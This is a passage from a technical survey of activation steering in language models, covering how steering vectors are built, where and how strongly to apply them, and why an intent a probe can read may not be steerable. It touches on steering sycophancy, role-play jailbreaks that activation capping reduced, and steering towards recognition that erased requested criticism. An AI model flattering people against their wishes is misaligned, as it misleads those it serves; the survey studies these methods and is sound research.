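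The averages are μ_R = (5, 6) and μ_C = (2, 2), so d = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the normalised vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new message with hidden state h = (2, 3) and steer it at strength α = 2:

h' = (2, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 4.6).

The state has moved 1.2 in the intent entry and 1.6 in the warmth entry. The experimenter meant to change the intent, but warmth changed more because the recognition messages were warmer. If the messages in each pair had been equally warm, u would have been (1, 0) and the same strength would have given (4, 3).

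Normalising d makes strengths comparable between directions. Without normalisation, α = 1 has a natural meaning, because adding d moves the average criticism state onto the average recognition state. Either convention works as long as the experimenter states which they used.

Difference of means is a sensible first choice because it has nothing to tune and needs only labelled examples, often one or two hundred. But it doesn't account for how much the hidden states vary within each intent. It also failed in Kwon's main experiment, though he tried it at only one layer.

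### Principal components and probe weights

With matched pairs, an experimenter can instead look for the direction that the individual differences have most in common. Writing d_i for the difference in pair i, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that makes

Σ (d_i · v)²

as large as possible. For the invented pairs this gives about (0.56, 0.83), close to the difference of means. Because of the square, swapping the two members of a pair changes nothing, so the method works even when the experimenter knows that two messages differ in intent but not which is which. For the same reason its sign is arbitrary, and a few labelled examples have to settle which end means recognition.

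The principal components have to be computed from the differences without centring, but standard software first subtracts the average. In the example, that leaves differences of (0, −2), (0, 2) and (0, 0), whose first component is (0, 1), which is pure warmth. The intent was the same size in every pair, so subtracting the average removed it.

The weights of a probe are another source of directions. Give each recognition message the label y = 1 and each criticism message y = −1. A logistic probe then chooses w and b to minimise

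Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i (w · h_i + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

and the steering direction is w / ‖w‖. The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary, or barely on the right side. The second keeps the weights small. With thousands of entries and a hundred examples, a great many choices of w separate the data perfectly, and the penalty λ decides among them.

A probe has the advantage of accounting for variation within each intent. If warmth varied widely among people who wanted the same thing, the probe would rely on it less than the difference of means does. The two directions can therefore differ, and the one that classifies better does not necessarily steer better. Many people rescale each entry to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting the probe. They must then divide each resulting weight by that entry's original standard deviation to express the weights in the model's own coordinates.

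### Recursive feature machines

A logistic probe can only draw a flat boundary between the two intents. A recursive feature machine (RFM) can learn a curved one and still yield a single direction. It begins with a predictor of the form

f(h) = Σ a_i K_M(h, h_i),

where h_i are the hidden states of the training examples, a_i are weights fitted to the labels by ridge regression, and K_M measures how similar two hidden states are. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards similarity. At first all directions count equally. The procedure then computes the gradient ∇f at each example, which points the way in which the prediction changes fastest, and builds a new matrix

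M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ.

The new M is the average gradient outer product of the predictor f, and it is largest along the directions that most change the prediction. The experimenter refits f with this M, recomputes M, and repeats both steps for a few rounds. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of the final M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applied this method to 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place. The paper reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, that the vectors transferred between human languages, and that combining vectors could steer a model towards several concepts at once. Most of the concepts describe who the model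 should sound like, and none is a sender's intent.

The added complexity may improve steering only a little. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on eleven tasks, such as making text more positive, giving step-by-step solutions and refusing unsafe requests. They built each vector from 50 to 200 labelled prompts and added it at every layer and token with one fixed strength. The table gives the average percentage score on 50 test prompts per task, along with two controls.

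| How the vector was made | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Logistic probe | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| RFM | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Random | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| One arbitrary neuron | 21.3 | 29.0 | 19.3 | 30.5 |

On the three larger models, the methods are within four points of one another, and with 550 total test prompts, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. But RFM led by a few points on those models when Hsu and colleagues let the steering strength vary with the input.

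The choice of token at which to record the hidden state can matter far more. Davarmanesh and colleagues reran the 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, using RFM throughout. Every prompt ended in the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. When they recorded the state at the first of these tokens, 74.5% of the fears were steerable, compared with 9% to 12% at each of the other three. Moods were more steerable at the third token (99%) than at the first (72.5%). The same pattern held for other ways of computing the direction, including difference of means and logistic probes.

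Using the third token, as Beaglehole and colleagues had, gave an average of 49.3% over the five classes. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised this to 78.2% by choosing, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the prefix that names the concept. Always using the first token would have given 61.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing a token separately at each layer.

They also changed the labels. In ordinary training data, every prefixed prompt has the label 1, even though a fear of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the prefix, and success rose above 90%. The full procedure, which also selects layers, reached about 95%.

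An experimenter should therefore try several recording positions before concluding that an intent has no usable direction. The attention method would be harder to apply to intent because it requires a phrase that states the concept. When a sender only implies what they want, the evidence may be spread over the whole message.

### Single neurons and sparse features

A steering vector can also change a single entry of the hidden state, with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit is a precedent, but they knew that it tracked sentiment. Hsu and colleagues used the first entry at each layer without looking for one related to the task, and it worked no better than a random direction. This result doesn't rule out a useful neuron for some intent, but an experimenter would have to search for it, and there may be none.

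Sparse autoencoders offer better candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + Σ f_i(h) d_i.

Each d_i is the direction of one feature, and f_i(h) is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features. To find a feature for an intent, the experimenter runs both sets of messages through the autoencoder, looks for the features whose average activity differs most between the sets, and uses the corresponding d_i as the steering vector. Training the autoencoder takes a great deal of text, but the search then needs only a modest set of contrasting examples. An advantage of this method is that people can inspect a feature by reading the passages that activate it, so they could notice if it responds to birthdays and not to a wish for appreciation.

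A feature may be active whenever people want recognition and still have no influence on the reply. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) therefore proposes GradSAE, which ranks features by the gradient of the output as well as by their activity. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features has had mixed results. The best-known success is Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic made its model Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every reply. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre tried to reconcile this success with a later comparison that had ranked such features among the least effective ways of steering. Part of the explanation was that the range of workable steering strengths is narrow and easy to miss. A bridge is also a much more concrete target than an intent, and a given dictionary may not contain a feature for wanting recognition.

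### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All the directions so far come from the hidden states of examples. An experimenter can instead start with any vector v and adjust it until the model writes the desired replies. If x is a message and z a reply that suits its intent, training looks for the v that minimises

−Σ log p(z_t | x, z_<t ; v).

Here z_t is the next token of the desired reply, z_<t is the part before it, and the model runs with v added to its hidden states. The model's own weights stay fixed. This needs written replies, which cost more to produce than labels, though sometimes only a few. (Some researchers train vectors to reproduce the effect of a prompt instead.)

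The method targets the behaviour directly, so it can succeed where contrasting examples give a poor vector. But training may settle on any direction that makes the replies likely, even one unrelated to intent. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. They tested two related techniques, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, and ReFT, which does the same for its hidden states. Each technique learned one direction per layer from ten sample replies per task. Across ten tasks, LoRA beat fixed-strength RFM vectors on all four models, and ReFT did so on three. But when used as probes, the learned directions had an average accuracy across layers of only 68% to 74%, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for RFM directions.

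LoRA and ReFT also let the size of the change depend on the input, which may explain much of their success. Hsu and colleagues tested a random direction with a trained, input-dependent strength. It scored 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the RFM vector scored at a fixed strength. Evidently, a trained intervention can steer well even along a direction with no particular meaning. Experimenters who want to claim control through the sender's intent should therefore check that the trained direction also distinguishes messages by intent.

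### LatentQA: specifying an intent in words

Each of these methods needs new examples for each new intent. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, tried to replace them with a question and an answer. They trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the hidden states of the first, the target model. The training has four steps:

1. Put an instruction, called the control, in front of an ordinary request, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"
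2. Have another language model write questions and answers about the effect, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate".
3. Run the target model on the prompt and record its hidden states at a middle layer. For the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this was layer 15.
4. Insert those states into the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, as though they were the opening of its own input. Add the question, and train the decoder to produce the answer.

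In the third step, the researchers often withheld the hidden states of the control and kept only those of the request that followed, because the decoder could otherwise have copied the word "pirate" from the hidden states at that word. For much the same reason, Kwon took his measurements in the ending that his messages shared.

The control gave the model a goal in 4,670 of the 16,732 training items, a persona in 3,359, and information to use in the rest. After training, the decoder could answer questions about cases outside its training data. In one test, a hidden instruction told the target model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, none of whom had appeared in training. The decoder's answers identified 92% of them using only hidden states recorded on the user's messages. The figure was 12% with a one-billion-parameter model instead of an eight-billion-parameter one.

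Control runs the same machinery backwards. The experimenter writes a question q and the answer a that the decoder ought to give. For intent, these might be "What does the person writing want?" and "To have their work recognised". The gradient of the answer's log-probability shows how to change the hidden state h so that the decoder becomes more likely to give it, and the experimenter takes repeated small steps of size η:

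h ← h + η ∇_h log p(a | h, q).

After enough steps, the decoder gives the desired answer. The gradient depends on h, so the change can differ between messages, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for all of them.

Pan and colleagues carried the gradient through the hidden states into the target model's weights, so that the model would produce the altered hidden states by itself. Their control results therefore come from a form of fine-tuning rather than activation steering in the strict sense. The effect was modest in the one test that used a standard benchmark. Given pairs of sentences with and without a stereotype, the unaltered model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped version in 64.3% of cases. An instruction to be unbiased raised this to 67.9%, LatentQA lowered it to 60.9%, and fine-tuning the model to imitate a conventional steering vector lowered it to 61.5%.

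The method is promising but untried for a sender's intent. The goals and personas in the training data belonged to the model, so the decoder would have to generalise to answer questions about what the *user* wants. Pan and colleagues list the limited variety of their data as a weakness, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also names generalisation as a challenge for LatentQA. Training on more varied data, the approach taken in *Activation Oracles* (2025), may help. That paper also mentions an earlier decoder trained to describe what a model believes about its user, which is closer to the problem of reading a sender's intent.

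Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a decoder may describe a hidden state incorrectly, since nobody has a correct description to check it against. This is a greater risk for control than for reading, because following the gradient can lead to any hidden state that produces the desired answer, including one that the decoder describes incorrectly. A separate probe trained on contrasting messages would give some protection, because a state that produces an error in the decoder may not produce one in the probe.

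### What to record

A published vector is of limited use without an account of where it came from. Someone who wants to rebuild it needs:

- the exact version of the model and the chat format, because the tokens that open the assistant's turn may be where the hidden states come from
- every example, with its label, its phrasing group and the set it belonged to, including those set aside for testing
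- the layer and token position of the recordings
- the formula, with any centring or rescaling and the value of settings such as λ
- the length of the vector before and after normalisation, and the typical length of a hidden state at that layer
- which intent a positive strength favours
- the layers and tokens at which the experimenter adds the vector, and how the strength is divided among them
- the scores on the test examples, alongside scores for shuffled labels.

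The division of steering strength across layers is easy to get wrong. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numerical ratings that language models give of their own states, steered at five neighbouring layers and added a fifth of the stated strength at each. Applying the full stated strength at every layer would make the steering five times too strong.

It also helps to record how much the direction depends on the particular examples. bamdad's blog post *Same recipe, different curves* describes rebuilding a direction for formal language from random selections of 90% of 69 pairs. The cosine between the rebuilt versions was 0.97 on a Qwen model and 0.83 on a Llama model, with one comparison as low as 0.71. bamdad counts both directions as stable. That seems generous for the Llama model, because the selections shared most of their pairs and a cosine of 0.83 still means the vectors were about 34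 degrees apart.

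## Choosing the layer, the token position and the strength

After finding a direction, an experimenter must choose which layer and tokens to add it to, and how strongly. These settings interact, since a strength that has no effect at one layer can ruin the text at another. The safest way to choose them is to test combinations on development data, meaning messages that are not used to find the direction or in the final test.

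### Finding the layer

Kwon's sweep showed that the layer where a probe best detects an intent may be the wrong place to steer. Choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth is not reliable either. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched for the best layer for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. On the three models with 32 layers, the best layers were 11 to 16. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they were 17 to 19.

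Copying a layer from another study of the same model is risky too. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found layer 12 best for making the model adopt a persona, Raj settled on layers between 12 and 16, and Kwon steered towards recognition at layer 19. The studies differed in the attribute they steered, the kind of vector and the search method, so it is hard to say which of these changed the best layer.

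Raj searched in two stages to reduce the number of settings tested. The first stage tries every layer at strengths of +1 and −1 and finds the layer where the target behaviour differs most between the two. The second tries four strengths in each direction on the nine layers around it. For a 32-layer model, this takes 136 settings, compared with 256 for trying all eight strengths at every layer. Raj then chose the layer with the largest sum of the best increase and the best decrease in that behaviour. If the aim is only to steer towards recognition, it makes more sense to rank the layers by that effect alone.

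The layer with the largest effect on the target behaviour may also have the largest side effects. In a separate experiment, Raj steered each behaviour while measuring the other six, always with a vector a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. The average unintended change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, but no more than 0.016 at the six other depths. On the Llama and Mistral models, 15 of the 21 layers chosen for steering lie at that depth. It therefore seems wise to keep two or three good layers as candidates until their side effects are known.

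### Which tokens to steer

An experimenter can add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. The alternatives are to add it at every token the model generates, or to start strongly and taper off. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared the three on Mistral-7B. They steered the model to answer English questions in another language, and to write more or less formally or safely. In the tapering schedule, the strength at the i-th of M tokens was

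α_i = α_max × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)),

so over five tokens, a starting strength of 4 would give 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Steering only the first token generally worked badly, except for safe and formal answers, which the model gave even without steering. For example, when steered towards Italian on a question about two types of desert, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", then continued as if it were the English word, explaining what happens due to the arid climate. Steering every token at strength 1 produced a proper Italian answer, while strength 4 produced Italian nonsense. Tapering the strength kept the control and disturbed the text less than constant steering from the same starting strength. For formality, though, even gentle steering noticeably damaged the text under both schedules.

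This 2024 study covers a single model, and none of the properties is an intent. Kwon's main model drifted back into advice in longer replies despite steering throughout generation, and tapering would probably have made that worse. Steering every generated token is the sensible default for intent, but tapering is worth trying if replies begin well and then become garbled.

### Raising the strength

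A strength of 2 means little unless one knows how long the vector is and how long the hidden states are. Raj therefore reports a relative strength,

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and r the average length of a hidden state at that layer. Kwon built the same ratio into his steering equation.

The experimenter starts with a low strength and raises it in small steps, scoring the target behaviour and the coherence of the text at each step, and stops when the behaviour levels off or coherence falls. If two strengths work about equally well, the lower is better. Across Raj's steered models, prediction of ordinary text got worse as relative strength rose, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The test replies should be as long as those the finished system will write, because a strength that works for two sentences may not work for ten.

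Even relative strengths don't carry over between models. Based on development messages, Kwon chose a relative strength of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Steering as a shift in belief

Bigelow and colleagues have an account of why behaviour responds to strength in the way it does. They treat what the model writes as depending on its belief that a certain concept applies, for example that it is answering as a narcissist. Belief here is only a probability, p. By Bayes's rule, the odds on a concept after some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Worked examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the odds beforehand. Writing α for the strength, as before, the formula is

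log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^(1−k).

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 0.5. The constant b is its starting level, and a is how much one unit of strength changes it. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is their weight, and k makes each further example count for less.

Steering shifts a linear probe's score by the same amount whatever the message. In their steering term, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of the behaviour shift in the same way. This can't hold at every layer, because when Kwon steered at layer 24, he must have changed the probe's score there, yet the replies hardly changed. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that steering worked at only one layer or a few, and their account describes steering at those layers.

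It predicts an S-shaped response. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it raises 0.02 only to 0.05 and 0.95 only to 0.98. As the vector's strength increases, a model can therefore seem unaffected at first, then change abruptly, then stop responding because the probability is already close to 1.

Steering and examples can also substitute for each other. With invented constants b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples for the behaviour to reach a 50% probability, because √16 = 4 cancels the −4. At a steering strength of 1, it needs only 4. If hints in a person's message count as evidence in the same way, a vector would need less strength when the message already suggests the intent. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used only lists of answered questions as evidence.

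The main tests asked the model yes/no questions about whether it would say a given statement. Bigelow and colleagues covered five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one, with 0 to 128 examples in the prompt. For each persona, they averaged the model's probabilities at every combination of 29 strengths and 25 numbers of examples, then fitted the four constants to these 725 values. On strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and at 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B.

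This is impressive for four constants, though the test is a little easier than it sounds. The left-out strengths mostly lay between others that the fit had used, and many of the probabilities were close to 1, so any smooth curve that rises and flattens would have done fairly well. The account also stops holding at very large strengths, where the probability fell back towards 0.5, as if the choice were random. On another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

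Neither Bigelow and colleagues nor Kwon compared this account with the birdhouse results, but anyone can do so roughly by hand. Kwon's three points for Qwen2.5-3B, and their log-odds, are:

| Strength | Share of replies honouring the intent | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 3.89 |

If the log-odds change linearly with strength, their value at strength 0.5 should be 2.26, halfway between the end points, which corresponds to a share of 0.91. The observed share was 0.82, and with 60 messages its 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.92, so the prediction is just inside it. A straight line through the shares themselves predicts 0.815, which is very close to the observed share.

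These points are therefore compatible with the belief account but give no reason to prefer it. The top point is also sensitive to single replies, since it represents 59 replies out of 60 and one more failure would have lowered the prediction to 0.88. A real test would need many more messages and several strengths between 0 and 1.

### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

To claim that a direction matters, an experimenter has to compare it with others at the same strength. Experimenters usually do this by giving all the vectors the same length, as Kwon did with his random directions. But two vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts, because the model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

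A better measure looks at the output itself. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence says how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability of the next token x without steering, and q(x) is its probability with steering. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5 without steering. One vector changes their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and another of the same length changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergences are 0.02 and 0.51, so the second vector disturbs the output about 25 times as much.

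Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain the mismatch with an approximation for small pushes,

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv,

where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to each direction. Fixing the length of v leaves vᵀFv free to vary. The formula also shows how to correct the mismatch. Because the divergence grows with the square of the strength, dividing the second vector's strength by five brings the two roughly level.

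The matching has to use unrelated text, because the learned vector is supposed to change the output on relevant messages. Luo and colleagues set aside a bank of neutral prompts and measured the divergence over 16 tokens. They adjusted the strength of each direction, learned or random, until the average divergence fell between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the target behaviour. The match holds only for prompts like those in the bank and for continuations of about 16 tokens.

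Matching makes the comparison fairer, but random directions still have an effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and measured the change in its preference between two answers. The learned direction changed this preference by 4.23. The 320 random directions with matched divergence changed it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none changed it as much as the learned direction did.

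### How much steering a model can take

A strength that changes the target behaviour may also make the model worse at other tasks. Under Raj's selection rule, the experimenter decides which capabilities to protect and how much loss to tolerate, then picks the strength that changes the behaviour most within that limit. Repeating this for several limits traces what Raj calls a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest change in behaviour available at each limit on capability loss.

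The protected capabilities were accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, school science and common sense. The limits were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A strength counted as safe only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy was above the limit on all three benchmarks. If no strength qualified, the rule left the model unsteered. The vectors were differences of means, and each behaviour was scored by the probability the model gave to whichever of two answers showed it.

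Raj made 168 choices, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours, two steering directions and three limits. These gave 109 distinct settings with a nonzero strength, called operating points. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. The average gain was 0.124, which would raise an answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.62. The gain had been 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings, so choosing them on that data had hardly inflated it.

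Capability held up less well. At the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both their effect and their capabilities on new questions. The number that kept both rose to 40 of 55 at the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 at the 5-point limit. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, as Raj says, because with 1,500 questions the interval alone can account for most of the limit.

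At each operating point, Raj then compared the learned direction with 20 controls of each of three kinds: random directions of equal length, directions from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions with equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The average gain for every kind of control was below 0.005. The learned direction beat practically all 20 equal-length controls at 105 of the 109 points, practically all 20 equal-divergence controls at 92, and practically all 20 shuffled-label controls at 79.

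The figure for shuffled labels is probably lower because the effects of shuffled-label directions can cancel out when averaged, even if individual directions steer quite well. When Luo and colleagues shuffled labels on their own data, a quarter of the resulting directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the true direction, while others pointed the opposite way.

These limits prevent only the losses that the experimenter measures. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, although with only 64 problems per test, just 14 of the 56 results were clearly losses. The effects on multiple-choice questions also did not always appear in free writing. When another language model rated open-ended replies from 0 to 4, the sycophancy ratings rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination,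 steering in either direction raised the rating slightly.

None of the seven behaviours is a sender's intent, but the rule is easy to apply to intent as well. For a recognition vector, the first thing to protect is criticism that people ask for. At the strength Kwon used on Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all of this criticism disappeared, which would exceed any reasonable limit. A lower strength might stay within the limit, but the model would then satisfy fewer wishes for recognition.

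### Steering only as much as needed

A fixed vector pushes just as hard on a reply that is already right as on one that is going wrong. Scalena and colleagues proposed setting the strength afresh at each token. Their method computes the next-token probabilities twice, once without steering (p_i) and once at a strength of 2 (q_i), keeps only the likeliest tokens, and sets

α_i = min(KL(p_i ‖ q_i), 2).

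The strength drops towards zero when steering would change little. In tests that steered Mistral-7B towards two properties at once, such as Italian and informality, this method gave the best balance between control and fluency in most cases, and the strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. It requires extra computation at every step. For recognition, it would have an advantage over a tapering schedule, because the strength would rise again if the unsteered model were about to turn to advice. The method appears to be untested for any sender's intent.

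Another option is to steer only when a condition is met. With a probe score s and a threshold t, the rule is

h' = h + αv if s > t, and h' = h otherwise.

Steering intent almost requires reading the person's intent first and then deciding whether to steer. Kwon found that a probe on Qwen2.5-3B can read the intent at layer 24, before the layers where steering works, so deciding doesn't require a second pass through the model. The experimenter should decide once, at the end of the person's message, because the reply will soon contain the effects of steering.

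The threshold matters more than a probe's accuracy suggests. If 900 of 1,000 messages come from people who want criticism and 100 from people who want recognition, and the probe is right 95% of the time about both groups, the rule would steer the replies to 95 of the people who want recognition and 45 of those who want criticism. About a third of the steered replies would then go to the wrong people. Raising the threshold t reduces these errors but misses more people who want recognition. Raj also mentions GAPS, a 2026 method that gates individual entries of the hidden state and reportedly gives a better trade-off between behaviour and capability.

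Capping limits the result of steering instead of its strength. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this to a direction that separates a model's default manner as a helpful assistant from the other characters it can play. If v has length 1, the projection h · v says how far the hidden state lies along the direction, and the rule is

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

The intervention leaves a state unchanged if its projection onto v is at least τ, and otherwise raises the projection to exactly τ. For example, with v = (0, 1) and τ = 4, (2, 5) stays the same and (2, 3) becomes (2, 4).

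The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, about the average for ordinary assistant replies. They capped eight neighbouring layers of Qwen3-32B and sixteen of Llama-3.3-70B, at every token. On prompts that use role-play to elicit harmful answers, harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four benchmarks. They seem to have picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller. The normal range also depends on the input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English did not transfer to other languages.

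A floor suits a property that should always stay in one range. A sender's intent varies between messages, so a floor on "wants recognition" would also raise the projection of messages whose senders wanted criticism. If the floor were applied only when a probe detected a wish for recognition, it could work better than adding a fixed amount. With τ set to the average projection of messages that do seek recognition, the floor would raise lower projections to that level and leave the rest unchanged.

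## Why an intent that can be read may not be steerable

On Qwen2.5-3B, Kwon's probe identified the sender's intent perfectly at layer 24, but steering at that layer changed almost nothing. These results are compatible because the probe is a classifier outside the model, and its weights only have to separate the labelled examples. The model's later layers have their own weights, learned by training to predict text, and they need not respond to the combination of numbers that the probe uses.

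Decodability also comes in degrees. An intent is weakly decodable if a probe beats chance on messages it has not seen, which it may do by detecting only a correlate of the intent. An intent is strongly decodable if the probe is highly accurate and stays accurate when the experimenter changes the wording, the topic and whatever else tends to accompany the intent. Strong decodability is better evidence that the hidden states carry the intent, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with it. Only an intervention can test whether the intent is steerable.

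### The best detector and the difference between the classes

A little algebra shows why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Let d = μ_R − μ_C again be the difference of means. Messages with the same intent vary in topic, length and mood, so their hidden states scatter around that intent's mean. The covariance matrix Σ describes this scatter, or noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each hidden-state entry, and its other cells describe how each pair of entries varies together. For simplicity, suppose Σ is the same for both intents.

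A probe with weights w gives the two intents average scores that differ by w · d, and within each intent its scores have variance wᵀΣw. A good detector makes the gap large compared with the spread, so it maximises

(w · d)² / (wᵀΣw).

Doubling w leaves this ratio unchanged, so one can hold the denominator at 1 and maximise w · d. At the maximum, the gradient of w · d, which is d, must be parallel to the gradient of wᵀΣw, which is 2Σw. Therefore Σw is proportional to d, and

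w ∝ Σ⁻¹d.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. It points along d only in special cases, such as when the scatter is equal in every direction.

Suppose hidden states have two entries and d = (1, 0), so the intents differ only in the first entry. Within each intent, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. This gives Σ⁻¹d = (1, −0.9)/0.19, so the best detector points along (1, −0.9). Perhaps both entries rise when a message is chatty, and the first also rises when the sender wants recognition. The detector then subtracts most of the chattiness from the first entry, which makes the intent easier to detect.

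Along d, the gap between the two intents' average scores is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. Along the detector, (1, −0.9), the gap is also 1, but the variance is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, so the standard deviation is 0.44. If the scatter is normally distributed and the intents are equally common, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies a share Φ(gap / (2 × standard deviation)) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is Φ(0.5) = 69% along d and Φ(1.15) = 87% along the detector. The cosine between the two directions is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, which corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees.

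Steering the average criticism state by adding d gives exactly the average recognition state. Adding (1, −0.9) instead changes the first entry by the same amount but also lowers the second entry, which has nothing to do with intent, by 0.9. Among recognition messages with an average first entry, the second entry has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the steered state is about two standard deviations from a typical one. Later layers that respond to chattiness would also respond to that change.

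Multiplying the detector by Σ gives Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along d. The weights of a good probe separate the intent from the noise, whereas d is how the hidden state differs when the intent is present. Even moving the hidden state along d may not change the reply, because d only shows where two sets of hidden states lie, and the effect of the movement depends on the rest of the model.

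### Between the two directions in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the trade-off in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions between the detector and the difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the best detector, and a very large λ gives d. In the example above, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.45), which classifies 79% correctly. Sadeghi and Becker tried thirteen values of λ and d itself, for the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They compared the directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text.

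Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per entry. There the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, meaning a random example with the property scored higher than a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time. Along d, the AUC was only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best closer to d, with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, the best direction for steering was at least as close to d as the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases.

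For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as d did, but for sentiment it steered about as well as d. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than d, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

Reading and steering also differed when Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to transfer directions from one model to another. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference-of-means vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The models may therefore be more alike in how these properties can be read than in how they can be changed, though imperfect maps could account for part of the loss.

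None of this concerns a sender's intent, and Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detectors from a formula instead of training probes. Still, their results make it seem less likely that Kwon's difference-of-means direction failed because of the method. At the later layers where his logistic vector worked, the difference of means might work as well or better.

### Signals that steering could not exploit

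Several studies have found a readable signal, but steering along it did not produce the desired behaviour. Liu (2026, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*) examined medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026, *Detection Without Correction*) looked for signs that an answer to a trivia question was wrong. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. Walsh and Barkett (2026, *Representation Without Control*) gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gains and losses that were either settled or only on paper, then asked it to place a bet. In people, this difference affects how much risk they take afterwards.

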